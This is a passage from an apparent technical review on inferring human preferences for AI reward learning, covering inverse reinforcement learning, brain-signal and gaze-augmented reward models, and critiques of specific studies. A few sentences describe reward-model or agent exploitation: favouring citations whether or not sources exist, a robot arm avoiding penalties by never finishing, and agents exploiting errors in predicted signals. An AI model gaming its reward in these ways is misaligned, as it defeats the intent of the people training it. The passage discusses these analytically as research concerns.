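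Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to a similar example. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finished on the last day, its estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise. The other model allowed that she might discount the future in this inconsistent way, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care enough.

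Testing how well models predict behaviour may not reveal which one is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, while one who understands the goal but is wrong about her schedule on two days predicts only 98. The first observer's predictions will fail badly later, when a shortcut to the goal appears and she stops working.

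A choice can also be a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL system could infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Similarly, if labelers prefer answers with citations because they expect those answers to be accurate, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to answers with citations, whether or not the sources exist.

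*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* warns that the commonly used models of behaviour are all much simpler than the real relationship between preferences and behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) test whether they can get people to express preferences in the way a chosen model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. This could make the model fit better, but people who answer more predictably may still be wrong about what they want.

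A more flexible approach estimates preferences and flaws in decision-making together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models that play economic games, and their method illustrates the difficulty well. A player that contributes little to a shared fund may put little weight on its partner's payoff, or may neglect later rounds. Suppose a contribution costs the player 0.5 now, gives the partner 0.8, and brings the player 0.6 in the next round. The net benefit is

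$$-0.5+0.8a+0.6\delta$$

where $a$ is the weight on the partner's payoff and $\delta$ the weight on the next round. If the player contributes half the time, the net benefit is about zero. This fits a moderately generous player with $a=0.25$ and $\delta=0.5$. It also fits a selfish player with $\delta=0.83$, or a very generous one with $a=0.625$ that ignores the future.

The last round of a game helps because no rounds follow it, so $\delta$ drops out. Abels and colleagues also use a prior that favours explanations with fewer flaws. This prior is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it would be harder to defend for people, who are known to have many flaws.

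### What brain data can separate

Brain recordings might help because they are evidence of how a person reached a decision. Steinhardt and Evans mention a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what happened in his mind beforehand, which is not in the data an IRL algorithm receives.

In a more detailed example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house with three kings. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.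 But this works only if the names of the variables accurately describe what they represent, and the neurons in a brain aren't labelled.

Zhu offers a general condition for when brain data can separate two such explanations. The paper is conceptual, appeared in a student journal after peer review, and gives only a short sketch of the proof, so its argument deserves a close check. Take two models that predict the same choices. The probability of the choices $a$ and the brain signals $n$ is

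$$P(a,n)=P(a)\,P(n\mid a)$$

The two models agree on $P(a)$, so only $P(n\mid a)$ can separate them. Each signal is an encoded variable plus noise,

$$n=f(z)+\varepsilon$$

where $z$ might be a value or a prediction error, and $f$ is the encoding, which plays the part of a measurement equation. Zhu's proposition is that the models separate exactly when they imply different distributions of $f(z)$ given the choices. The noise blurs both distributions in the same way. For normal noise, and many other kinds, two different distributions always remain different after blurring.

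The proposition requires several assumptions. The noise must have a mean of zero, have the same distribution in both models, and be independent of the hidden variables, the choices, and the noise at other times and in other signals. The analyst must choose a limited family of encodings in advance and use it for both models. The recording must be fast enough to follow the hidden variable, or the encoding must include the averaging that a slow scanner performs. Both models must describe the same environment. Independent noise is probably the hardest condition to meet, since a nuisance factor such as arousal can depend on the situation and also affect the signal.

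The proof is sound for whole recordings, but the proposition compares the two models one moment at a time. Suppose one model predicts that a craving lasts all evening and another predicts that it comes and goes. Both could give the same probability of craving at any moment. A recording of the whole evening would distinguish them, but Zhu's condition implies that it would not. Comparing the distributions of whole sequences fixes this error.

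The proposition also assumes that each model's encoding is known, but an analyst usually has to estimate it. An affine encoding is the usual straight-line measurement equation, and a monotone encoding can be any increasing function. Suppose model A predicts values of 1, 2 and 3 in three situations.

| Rival model | Predicted values | Separable from A with affine encodings? | With monotone encodings? |
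|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 4, 6 | No | No |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | Yes | No |
| D | 1, 3, 2 | Yes | Yes |

If the encoding can be any monotone function, the signal can only separate models that rank the situations differently. Affine encodings don't always separate models that predict signals of different sizes, although Zhu writes that they do. For example, if model B predicts values twice as large as model A's, halving B's loading makes the two predicted signals the same.

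Brain data could in principle show that the chess player wants to win. If she wanted to lose, a region whose activity rises with value would be more active when she expected to lose. But researchers must first know that the region's activity rises with value rather than falls. They learn this from experiments with things like food and money, in which they assume that people like what they choose. Brain data can therefore extend this normative assumption from easy cases to hard ones, but cannot replace it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply if $\pi$ included brain recordings, because for any reward function, some planner would produce both the moves and the recordings.

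### A smoker in the pub

Addiction is Zhu's main example. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as people who foresee that smoking now will make them want to smoke more later, and still think it worthwhile. In 2004 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that cues, such as the smell of smoke, can put addicts into a state in which they smoke regardless of their preferences. Zhu argues that the two theories imply the same choices but different prediction errors, so brain data could distinguish between them.

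Zhu doesn't calculate an example, and a simple one suggests that the answer depends on what the cue does. A woman smokes on 27 per cent of evenings at home and 88 per cent of evenings in the pub. Not smoking is worth 0 to her, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Here are three explanations:

- She enjoys smoking in company. A cigarette is worth −1 to her at home and 2 in the pub.
- The pub makes her short-sighted. A cigarette is worth 4 to her in the short run and −4 in the long run. At home she puts 62.5 per cent of the weight on the long run, which makes the cigarette worth −1. In the pub she puts only 25 per cent on it, which makes it worth 2.
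- The pub triggers a habit. A cigarette is worth −1 to her everywhere, but the cue adds 3 to her tendency to light up.

If we ignore later consequences, the prediction error is the value of the smoker's action minus the average value she expects in that place. Zhu assumes people learn from the utility they act on, so the short-sighted smoker's brain registers a cigarette in the pub as worth 2.

| In the pub | Enjoys company | Short-sighted | Habit |
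|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of smoking | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Value that drives learning | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Prediction error if she smokes | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Prediction error if she doesn't | −1.76 | −1.76 | 0.88 |

Habit is easy to separate from the other explanations, at least without noise. If she smokes out of habit, smoking slightly disappoints her and abstaining pleasantly surprises her. The other explanations predict the reverse, so even a monotone encoding would be enough to tell them apart from habit. But no amount of this kind of data can separate short-sightedness from the enjoyment of company, although only short-sightedness suggests that she is making a mistake. Zhu's claim that brain data would separate rational addiction from cue-triggered smoking is therefore true of some cue-triggered models and false of others. Recording short-run and long-run value separately might help,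 if that were possible.

Other behaviour may also help distinguish preferences from mistakes. For example, Becker and Murphy's model can't easily explain why a smoker would pay someone to lock her cigarettes away, because in that model having fewer options never makes anyone better off. Checking for this kind of behaviour costs much less than a brain scan.

Zhu accepts that current brain data cannot distinguish between theories of how young people start smoking. The evidence comes mostly from animals and from smokers who looked at cues in a scanner, not from people deciding whether to buy cigarettes. The British government's appraisal of what became the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans sales based on the buyer's date of birth, included no brain measurements.

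### No measurement selects the standard

Suppose researchers did establish that the pub makes this smoker short-sighted, and that removing the cues would cut her chance of smoking there from 88 to 27 per cent. Whether removing them would make her better off depends on the welfare criterion, the standard an evaluator uses to judge her life.

| Welfare criterion | Value of a cigarette | Effect of removing the cues, per visit |
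|---|---|---|
| Her long-run utility | −4 | +2.4 |
| Her short-run utility | 4 | −2.4 |
| What she wants at home | −1 | +0.6 |
| What she wants in the pub | 2 | −1.2 |

All four rows use the same facts about her. Zhu points out more generally that the welfare criterion plays no part in producing choices or brain signals, so the probability of observing them is the same whichever criterion is right. When two acceptable criteria disagree about a policy, the data cannot determine whether the policy helps.

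This follows almost immediately from how Zhu sets up the model, but it is hard to see how to avoid it. A brain scanner might one day measure pleasure, but the measurement would not show that welfare consists only of pleasure. The British appraisal valued each healthy year of life at £70,000. Data can help predict how many healthy years a policy will save, but officials still had to choose health as the standard.

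Steinhardt and Evans reach a similar conclusion about Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many hypothetical situations, but they would not want an AI system to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They discuss a proposal to rely on what people choose after careful reflection. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless. A recording might reveal the belief, but the developer would still have to decide whether to serve the person's current preference or the one they would have with better information.

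Developers of reward models make the same decision when they ask labelers for either a first impression or a considered judgment after checking the facts. Both are preferences, and a model could fit either one perfectly.

### Wanting and liking

Brain research suggests that wanting something and enjoying it are separate processes, which makes the choice of criterion harder to avoid. From the late 1980s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive reward-seeking. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they licked their lips as much as ordinary rats did when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it.

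Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting more than liking, and that addictive drugs can make people want them more and more without enjoying them more. The evidence from animals is strong, though it relies on facial reactions as a measure of pleasure. Wanting and liking are harder to separate in people.

This matters for joint models because several indicators may measure wanting. If choices, the speed of choosing and activity in the nucleus accumbens, which receives a lot of dopamine, all depend on wanting, while a rating of enjoyment depends mostly on liking, the first three will correlate with each other. The model will then estimate wanting as the hidden preference and treat the rating as a noisy measure of it, much as the three-indicator model estimated arousal instead of preference. If the developer cares about enjoyment, adding brain data could make the estimate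 worse for a smoker who craves cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

### Whether economists need brain data

Some economists reject this line of research. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic models describe choices, not the brain, so brain data cannot refute them. In their view, economists who call an option better for someone mean only that the person would choose it, not that it would make the person happier. They also object to economists who act like therapists and try to improve people's goals.

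Gul and Pesendorfer can also explain many apparent mistakes without looking at the brain. They had earlier modelled people who choose to have fewer options because resisting temptation is unpleasant. The smoker who pays someone to lock up her cigarettes could be one of them, and her choices between sets of options would be evidence of this.

Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics* that economists already explain choices with hidden quantities, such as beliefs and attitudes to risk. If two theories fit the same choices, more evidence about those quantities could show which theory will predict new choices better. This is a good reply when choice data are scarce or the situation is new, as it often is for AI systems. It is weaker when behavioural data already determine how large a mistake is, as they may for a tax on sugary drinks. Zhu concedes that brain data add nothing in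 such cases.

Bernheim took a middle position in a 2009 appraisal that he called critical but hopeful. He doubted many of the claims made for neuroeconomics, and thought that economists could often study how choices respond to prices or policies without knowing how the brain produces them. But he and Rangel had also proposed that economists judge welfare by people's choices, excluding those made when people misunderstand their options. Brain data might help identify such choices, for example by showing that someone never took in a warning. Bernheim and Camerer later worked together on the experiment that predicted snack choices from brain responses.

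Bernheim's position seems the most useful for reward models. Suppose a labeler prefers an answer that contains a serious error, and a gaze recording shows that she never looked at the sentence with the error. A developer could discard her choice, or show her the sentence and ask again. Neither step requires measuring how much she values anything from the recording. The developer must decide that an informed choice counts for more than an uninformed one, but most people would accept that more readily than a claim that activity in a brain region shows what she really wants.

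Gul and Pesendorfer are right that brain data cannot show that a person's choices are bad for her. But their own standard of welfare is that a person is better off with whatever she would choose, and choice data cannot show that this standard is right. The standard also gives no clear answer for a smoker who would choose differently at home and in the pub.

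## Robots and simulated agents trained on brain responses

Several research groups have trained robots or simulated agents partly on people's brain responses. Most chose a task with a known right answer, such as putting a can in a marked place, which avoids the hard question of what a person wants. Having a known answer makes it easy to measure whether the feedback helps, but it limits what the results can show about preferences.

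### From brain response to reward

The usual signal is the error-related potential, a brief change in scalp voltage when someone notices a mistake. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, write that when people make an error in a choice task, the voltage near the front and centre of the scalp typically dips about 80 milliseconds later, and a larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the error. A machine's mistake can also trigger a response in someone watching, without that person having to press a button.

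Researchers first record people watching right and wrong actions, and train a decoder to tell the two apart. In the full procedure, a person then watches the agent as it learns. After each action, the decoder turns the person's EEG into a probability $p$ that they saw a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use this reward:

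$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{env}}+\alpha\,(0.5-p)$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward for finishing the task minus penalties for collisions, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the brain response. A $p$ of 0.9 subtracts $0.4\alpha$, a $p$ of 0.1 adds $0.4\alpha$, and a $p$ of 0.5 changes nothing.

The extra reward term helps most when the ordinary reward is sparse. A robot arm rewarded only for completing a job may move for a long time without receiving any feedback to learn from. A dense reward also scores partial progress, but someone has to design it. Adding feedback along the way is a form of reward shaping, and here the decoder supplies that feedback.

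The decoder doesn't have to be very accurate. If it outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 80 per cent of the time, for mistakes and correct actions alike, a mistake lowers the agent's reward by $0.3\alpha$ on average and a correct action raises it by $0.3\alpha$. The agent can still learn which is better, but more slowly. In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, a decoder was right about 60 per cent of the time, and a robot arm still learned a route in about nine rounds. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. If the decoder mistakes the watcher's response to any fast movement for an error response, the arm will learn to move slowly, and more data will not correct this.

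### The robot arm that nobody watched

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting other objects. The EEG came from 12 people. For each person, the researchers trained the decoder on the other 11, and its accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings and a similar task, with longer training.

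| Reward | Success rate, Kim, Shin and Lee | Success rate, Kim, Shin and Jang |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 22% |
| Sparse plus brain response | 39% | 37% at the best weight, 14% at the worst |
| Dense, designed by hand | 54% | Not tested |

While the simulated arm trained, both studies replayed brain responses recorded from the 12 people in an earlier experiment, when they were watching a real robot. They never saw the simulated arm, so these figures are only indirect evidence that brain feedback is almost as good as a carefully designed reward.

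Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recordings to what the arm was doing. Kim, Shin and Jang write only that they streamed the recordings through the decoder in sequence. If the recordings simply played in order, $p$ was unrelated to the arm's actions and could not indicate which ones were mistakes. Any improvement would then have come from something else, such as chance or the added randomness. If the simulation instead picked an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, a programmed rule decided what was wrong, and the EEG only added noise to that rule. In both cases, the arm received no human judgement of its movements. Replaying the decoder's outputs in a shuffled order would have shown whether their timing mattered.

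The first study also compared the arm's paths with a predefined expert path. The brain-trained arm took less direct paths than the arm with the dense reward. Kim, Shin and Lee attribute this to the brain-trained arm following people's preferences, but they did not compare its paths with anyone's preferences. By the end of training, its paths were also no more direct than those of the sparse-reward arm.

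Results in the second study varied so much between runs that the gain from 22 to 37 per cent is hard to interpret. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 120 independent runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size. The best weight is also uncertain. It was 0.7 in the first study and 0.3 in the second, where a weight of 0.5 did worse than no brain feedback. The two studies convert $p$ into a reward slightly differently, so their weights are not strictly comparable.

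Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplifies noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. Another possible explanation follows from the formula. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the arm succeeds. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $p$ typically at 0.2, each step earns 0.15, so finishing after 400 steps would forfeit 90 points, ignoring any discounting of later rewards. Unless the reward for success is more than 90 points, the arm earns more by avoiding mistakes and never finishing.

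### Learning with a person present

An older experiment is better evidence that a robot can learn from brain responses. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) had people direct a robot with hand gestures while it learned what the gestures meant. The robot could move left, right or forward. When it made a move the person had not intended, the decoder was supposed to detect an error response. The robot received a reward of 0 if the decoder detected one and 1 if it did not, and had no other source of reward.

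The decoder's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on mistakes and on correct moves) was 91 per cent for the seven people who took part with a simulated robot and 90 per cent for the seven who took part with a real one. In the tests with the real robot, people chose their own gestures, so the robot learned something that only the person knew.

Bayes' rule shows why a few responses are enough. Before the robot has learned anything, each of the three moves has a one-in-three chance of being the one the person wants. Suppose the robot moves left and the decoder, which is right 90 per cent of the time, detects no error. The probability that the gesture means "left" is then

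$$\frac{0.9\times\frac13}{0.9\times\frac13+0.1\times\frac23}=0.82$$

If the person repeats the gesture and a second move to the left also produces no error response, the probability rises to 98 per cent.

Other live experiments have had mixed results. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies of error responses in human-robot collaboration, with average accuracies from 54 to 87 per cent. All took place in laboratories. In most, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random in 20 to 35 per cent of trials. Such mistakes are convenient for training a decoder but less realistic than those a robot makes while learning.

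### Blood flow and agent performance

A group at Tufts University has tried fNIRS, which is slower than EEG but tolerates more movement. In Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 25 volunteers wore a headband over the prefrontal cortex while they watched or controlled an agent. The agent was a robot arm moving a cube, a lunar lander, or the bird in the game Flappy Bird. A decoder used about six seconds of recording to estimate whether the agent was performing well.

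The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. A perfect score is 1. The ranges cover the six combinations of agent and activity.

| Data used to train the decoder | Good or bad (chance 0.50) | Good, poor or worst (chance 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 0.79 on average | 0.75 on average |
| The same group of people | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
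| Other people only | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Other people, then a fifth of the new person's data | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |

*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier report that appears to describe the same volunteers. It gives 77 per cent for two levels and 72 per cent for three. It also found that most models transferred poorly to new people and tasks.

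The decoder did no better than chance on new people. Calibrating it with some of their own data helped a little. The later paper reports a 17 per cent improvement for two levels, but its published scores rise only from about 0.49 to 0.55 on average, a relative gain of about 13 per cent.

The scores within one person may also be too high. A new six-second window starts every second or two, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. If the researchers split the windows at random, the training and test sets overlap, a flaw that Leiva and colleagues warn about in EEG studies. Also, once the researchers' program made an agent fail, the agent kept failing until the end of the episode, so "bad" moments tend to come late. A slow drift in the recording could then help to predict them even if the volunteer had stopped paying attention, and some volunteers did call watching the lander and the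 bird boring.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. Neither 2025 paper involved training an agent. As with the arm, nobody watched the robot learn, but here each recording was paired with the robot action that the person had been watching or controlling, so it was clear which action each signal belonged to.

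Adding the decoder's output to the reward gave little or no benefit, but adding it to the robot's Q-values (its running estimates of how much future reward each action will bring) clearly sped up learning. The gains shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder's output, so they concluded that the neural signal was responsible.

The noise test does not quite show this. The researchers trained the decoder on all the available participants, using labels marking which actions were good. If it then scored the same recordings, it could have reproduced memorised labels, and noise would have spoiled those too. Using a decoder on people outside its training data would rule this out, but in the 2025 study such decoders performed at about chance. A comparison with the labels themselves would also show how much a perfect decoder could add.

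Even a perfect decoder would not measure preferences here, because the labels come from the programmed failures and from comparing each action with what ten near-optimal control programs would do. Someone who wanted the arm to take a slow, gentle path could be pleased with an action labelled bad. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect the participant's own judgment.

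### Predicting the driver's response

Having a person wear a sensor throughout training would be impractical when the agent needs a million attempts. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a network to predict a driver's brain response from what the driver sees.

Researchers recorded EEG from 32 people driving in virtual reality and kept the data from 20, excluding the others because of motion sickness or low engagement. The drivers followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers measured the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event, and divided the trials into two equal groups, one with high responses and one with low. They then trained a small network to predict the group from images of the scene, which it did with 82 per cent accuracy. During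 training, the simulated car lost up to one point per step, in proportion to the predicted probability of a high response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and was rewarded for keeping a suitable distance from the car in front.

The driving score combines distance covered with collisions avoided, up to a maximum of 100.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
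| With a reward model trained on choices | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted response clearly helped in emergency braking, but it may not have been better than the choice data. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five training runs, the 13-point difference is about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The choice data also came from three people, who made 2,000 comparisons in about ten hours.

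It is also unclear what the brain data contributed. The P3 was much larger when drivers had to brake than when a computer controlled the pedals and they only steered, although the car in front braked in both cases, so the response depended at least partly on having to act. The network probably learned to recognise scenes that require quick braking, and a penalty for such scenes would make a car keep its distance. A network trained to predict when people brake might have done as well without EEG. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this, and they describe their predictor as specific to the scenarios they used.

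A large P3 doesn't mean the driver dislikes the scene. A traffic light that turned green sooner than expected might also produce one, and the car would lose reward for it. The drivers were also responding to their own driving rather than the car's. An agent trained against any predicted signal might also find situations where the prediction is wrong, a risk that a later section covers.

### Mistakes and goals

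The live experiments show that a robot can use brain responses to detect when it has done something a person did not expect or intend. This is useful for someone who cannot speak or move easily. But an error response depends on a goal, which may not be something the person wants. For example, a volunteer who has to judge whether a robot arm is reaching for the red can may show an error response when it swerves towards the lemon, even if she doesn't care which one it picks up.

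In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Iturrate and colleagues had two people watch a virtual robot reach for one of five positions. They told them to treat the centre as correct, its neighbours as small errors and the outer positions as large ones. A decoder distinguished large from small errors with about 70 per cent accuracy for one person and 60 per cent for the other. The brain responses reflected error sizes defined by the instructions, not how much either person minded the errors. The researchers then applied the method to targets that the participants had picked themselves.

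Like the gestures, a freely picked target gives information about what someone wants at that moment. Error responses can therefore help an agent identify which of a few possible goals a person has already settled on. They reveal much less about how strongly she prefers one goal to another, or what she would give up for it. Choices leave these quantities uncertain, and researchers hope to find them in the neural value signals described earlier.

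Mistakes and surprises are also hard to separate in these experiments, because the mistakes are usually rare. Kim and Kirchner's decoder learned from recordings in which 11 per cent of the robot's actions were wrong, so it could have been detecting unusual actions instead of bad ones. In one study reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues, people preferred the more predictable of several ways for a robot arm to avoid awkward positions, and their error responses to it were weaker. The weaker responses could reflect that preference, but a response to surprise alone would give the same result. Experimenters could separate mistakes from surprises by making correct actions rare in some sessions, so that the surprising action is the one the person wanted.

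### What a joint model would change

None of these systems fits a joint latent-variable model. Each trains a decoder or predictor on programmed errors, performance labels or the size of a brain response, then feeds its output to the agent. A joint model would instead make the watcher's approval of an action, $u$, the latent variable. The brain response would be one indicator of it, and surprise, $s$, would be a nuisance factor:

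$$\text{brain response}=a-\lambda u+\kappa s+\text{error}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0 and both loadings are 0.5. A robot arm takes a clumsy but familiar route, with $u=-1$ and $s=0$. Later it finds a better route that the watcher has never seen, with $u=1$ and $s=2$. Ignoring noise, the brain response is 0.5 both times, so a decoder would penalise both routes equally. An analyst who knew the loadings and how surprising each route was could recover the correct values of $u$.

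To estimate the loadings, researchers would need at least one indicator of approval that doesn't depend on surprise in the same way, such as occasional ratings given after the watcher has seen a route several times. They could estimate surprise from how often the arm has taken each route before.

A joint model could also account for the watcher's state. Achanccaray and colleagues report that boredom and mental workload weaken error responses, but the robot-arm formula rewards any action that produces no detectable response. Suppose half of all actions are mistakes, and an attentive watcher responds to 90 per cent of mistakes and 10 per cent of correct actions. If she doesn't respond, there is a 10 per cent chance that the action was a mistake. If boredom lowers her response rate for mistakes to 50 per cent, that chance rises to 36 per cent. Given a measure of boredom, the model could treat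 the missing response as weaker evidence of approval, whereas a fixed decoder would give the same reward in both cases.

Donoso's proposal to predict brain signals and ratings together comes closest to a joint model. However, a large network could predict each from separate internal features, without representing any preference common to both. In a joint model, both predictions would have to depend on a single estimate of preference, with separate terms for surprise, effort and attention.

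## Language and image models guided by gaze and brain signals

Experiments with language and image models come closer than the robot experiments to testing whether bodily signals measure preferences, because there is seldom one right paragraph or picture. These systems give the signal to a reward model as an extra input, or train a decoder on explicit choices and ratings. They don't fit a joint latent-variable model either.

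### Gaze predicted from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, apparently the first reward model for text to use gaze. A separate network predicts how long a reader would look at each token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers did not record anyone reading the answers. The network learned from datasets in which an eye tracker recorded 12 to 23 people reading English texts. A second network predicts five measures, including how many times a reader looks at the word and how long the first look lasts.

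A language model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers. GazeReward passes the predicted reading times through a small network that turns them into lists of the same length. It either places these gaze embeddings before the text embeddings, between two special markers, or adds them to the text embeddings number by number. The rest is an ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

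Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested it on two datasets of answers from AI assistants: OASST1, in which volunteers ranked the answers, and HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated their helpfulness. Each provided about 6,000 training pairs and 400 test pairs. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Reward model built on | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best version with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best version with gaze |
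|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The published gains of up to 17 per cent are relative, and the largest is a rise of 9 percentage points. Picking the best of several versions slightly overstates the method's benefit, but every version beat the text-only model. However, the text-only models were weak, scoring between 41 and 51 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark, where guessing would give about 50. Mistral's rise from 41.2 to 60.5 per cent on that benchmark is therefore less impressive than it looks.

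Predicted gaze also cannot be a second indicator of anyone's preference. The prediction $g$ is calculated from the text $x$ alone, so

$$P(\text{choice}\mid x,g(x))=P(\text{choice}\mid x)$$

GazeReward receives the same predicted gaze for two labelers even if they disagree about an answer. The predicted gaze could still help a reward model trained on only 6,000 comparisons, perhaps by pointing it towards the words that readers dwell on. But the gaze versions also have extra trainable layers, which might help regardless of what numbers the layers receive. Shuffling the predicted gaze times among the words would show how much of the gain depends on gaze.

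### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, report the highest accuracy so far with this approach. GazeReward assigns all of the predicted reading time to the token under the reader's eyes, but people also take in nearby text. In English they see about 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, and only three or four to the left. Lee and colleagues therefore spread the time on token $j$ over each nearby token $i$ in proportion to

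$$e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

They use one width $\sigma$ for earlier tokens and another for later ones, and the reward model learns both during training. In their most accurate version on OASST1, the widths averaged 0.80 tokens for earlier tokens and 3.47 for later ones. With those widths, 19 per cent of the reading time for a token in the middle of a long text stays on that token, 9 per cent goes to earlier tokens and 72 per cent goes to later ones.

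The results below are averages over six training runs with Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | How gaze enters | Time kept on each token | Time spread over neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | In front of the text | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| OASST1 | Added to the text | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | In front of the text | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | In front of the text | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Lee and colleagues compare every row with GazeReward's original method and report no text-only model, so it is unclear whether spreading the gaze made it more useful or only less harmful. As the widths grow, every token gets nearly the same value, and gaze gives the reward model little information about which words matter. If the original method were adding noise, some smoothing would improve accuracy simply by reducing that noise.

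Other details also suggest that the gain has little to do with how people read. A symmetric spread, which does not match human vision, reached 74.2 per cent on OASST1, almost as high as the asymmetric one. On HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider to the left than to the right. The largest gain came on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI system, so better modelling of human attention is unlikely to explain it.

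### Recorded gaze and mouse movements

A recording of the labeler's gaze can contain information that the text does not. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the gaze of 59 online workers through ordinary webcams. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions on each, and judged the answers. In 695 cases they compared two answers side by side. A website logged their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second.

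Chang and colleagues summarised each recording by measures such as the time spent on each answer and how far down the worker read. They used these measures and the lengths of the texts to predict preferences with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model towards preferred answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, scored the small models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

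| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting choices | Gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Mouse, gaze and text length | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| The same without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The 64.2 per cent accuracy is too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measures by looking at all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. With every measure included, accuracy was 60.7 per cent. That is still about five points better than the text-only model, which was barely better than guessing, so recorded behaviour probably reveals something about the individual worker's preference.

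Most of that information came from the mouse. Workers had to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, so its movements showed how much of each answer they read, and they tended to finish the answers they liked. The random forest relied more on gaze when the answers were short. Adding gaze to the mouse data slightly improved the predictions but roughly halved the gain in answer quality. Chang and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to noise in the gaze data. Webcams are imprecise, and a laboratory eye tracker might do better.

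In a separate check, human annotators scored the models' answers before and after training. The annotators' scores fell by 0.41 points after training on text-only predictions and rose by 0.38 points after training on the mouse and gaze predictions. The scores given by GPT-4.1 mini had risen by 0.47 in both cases. This supports using the recorded signals but also casts doubt on the score gains in the table.

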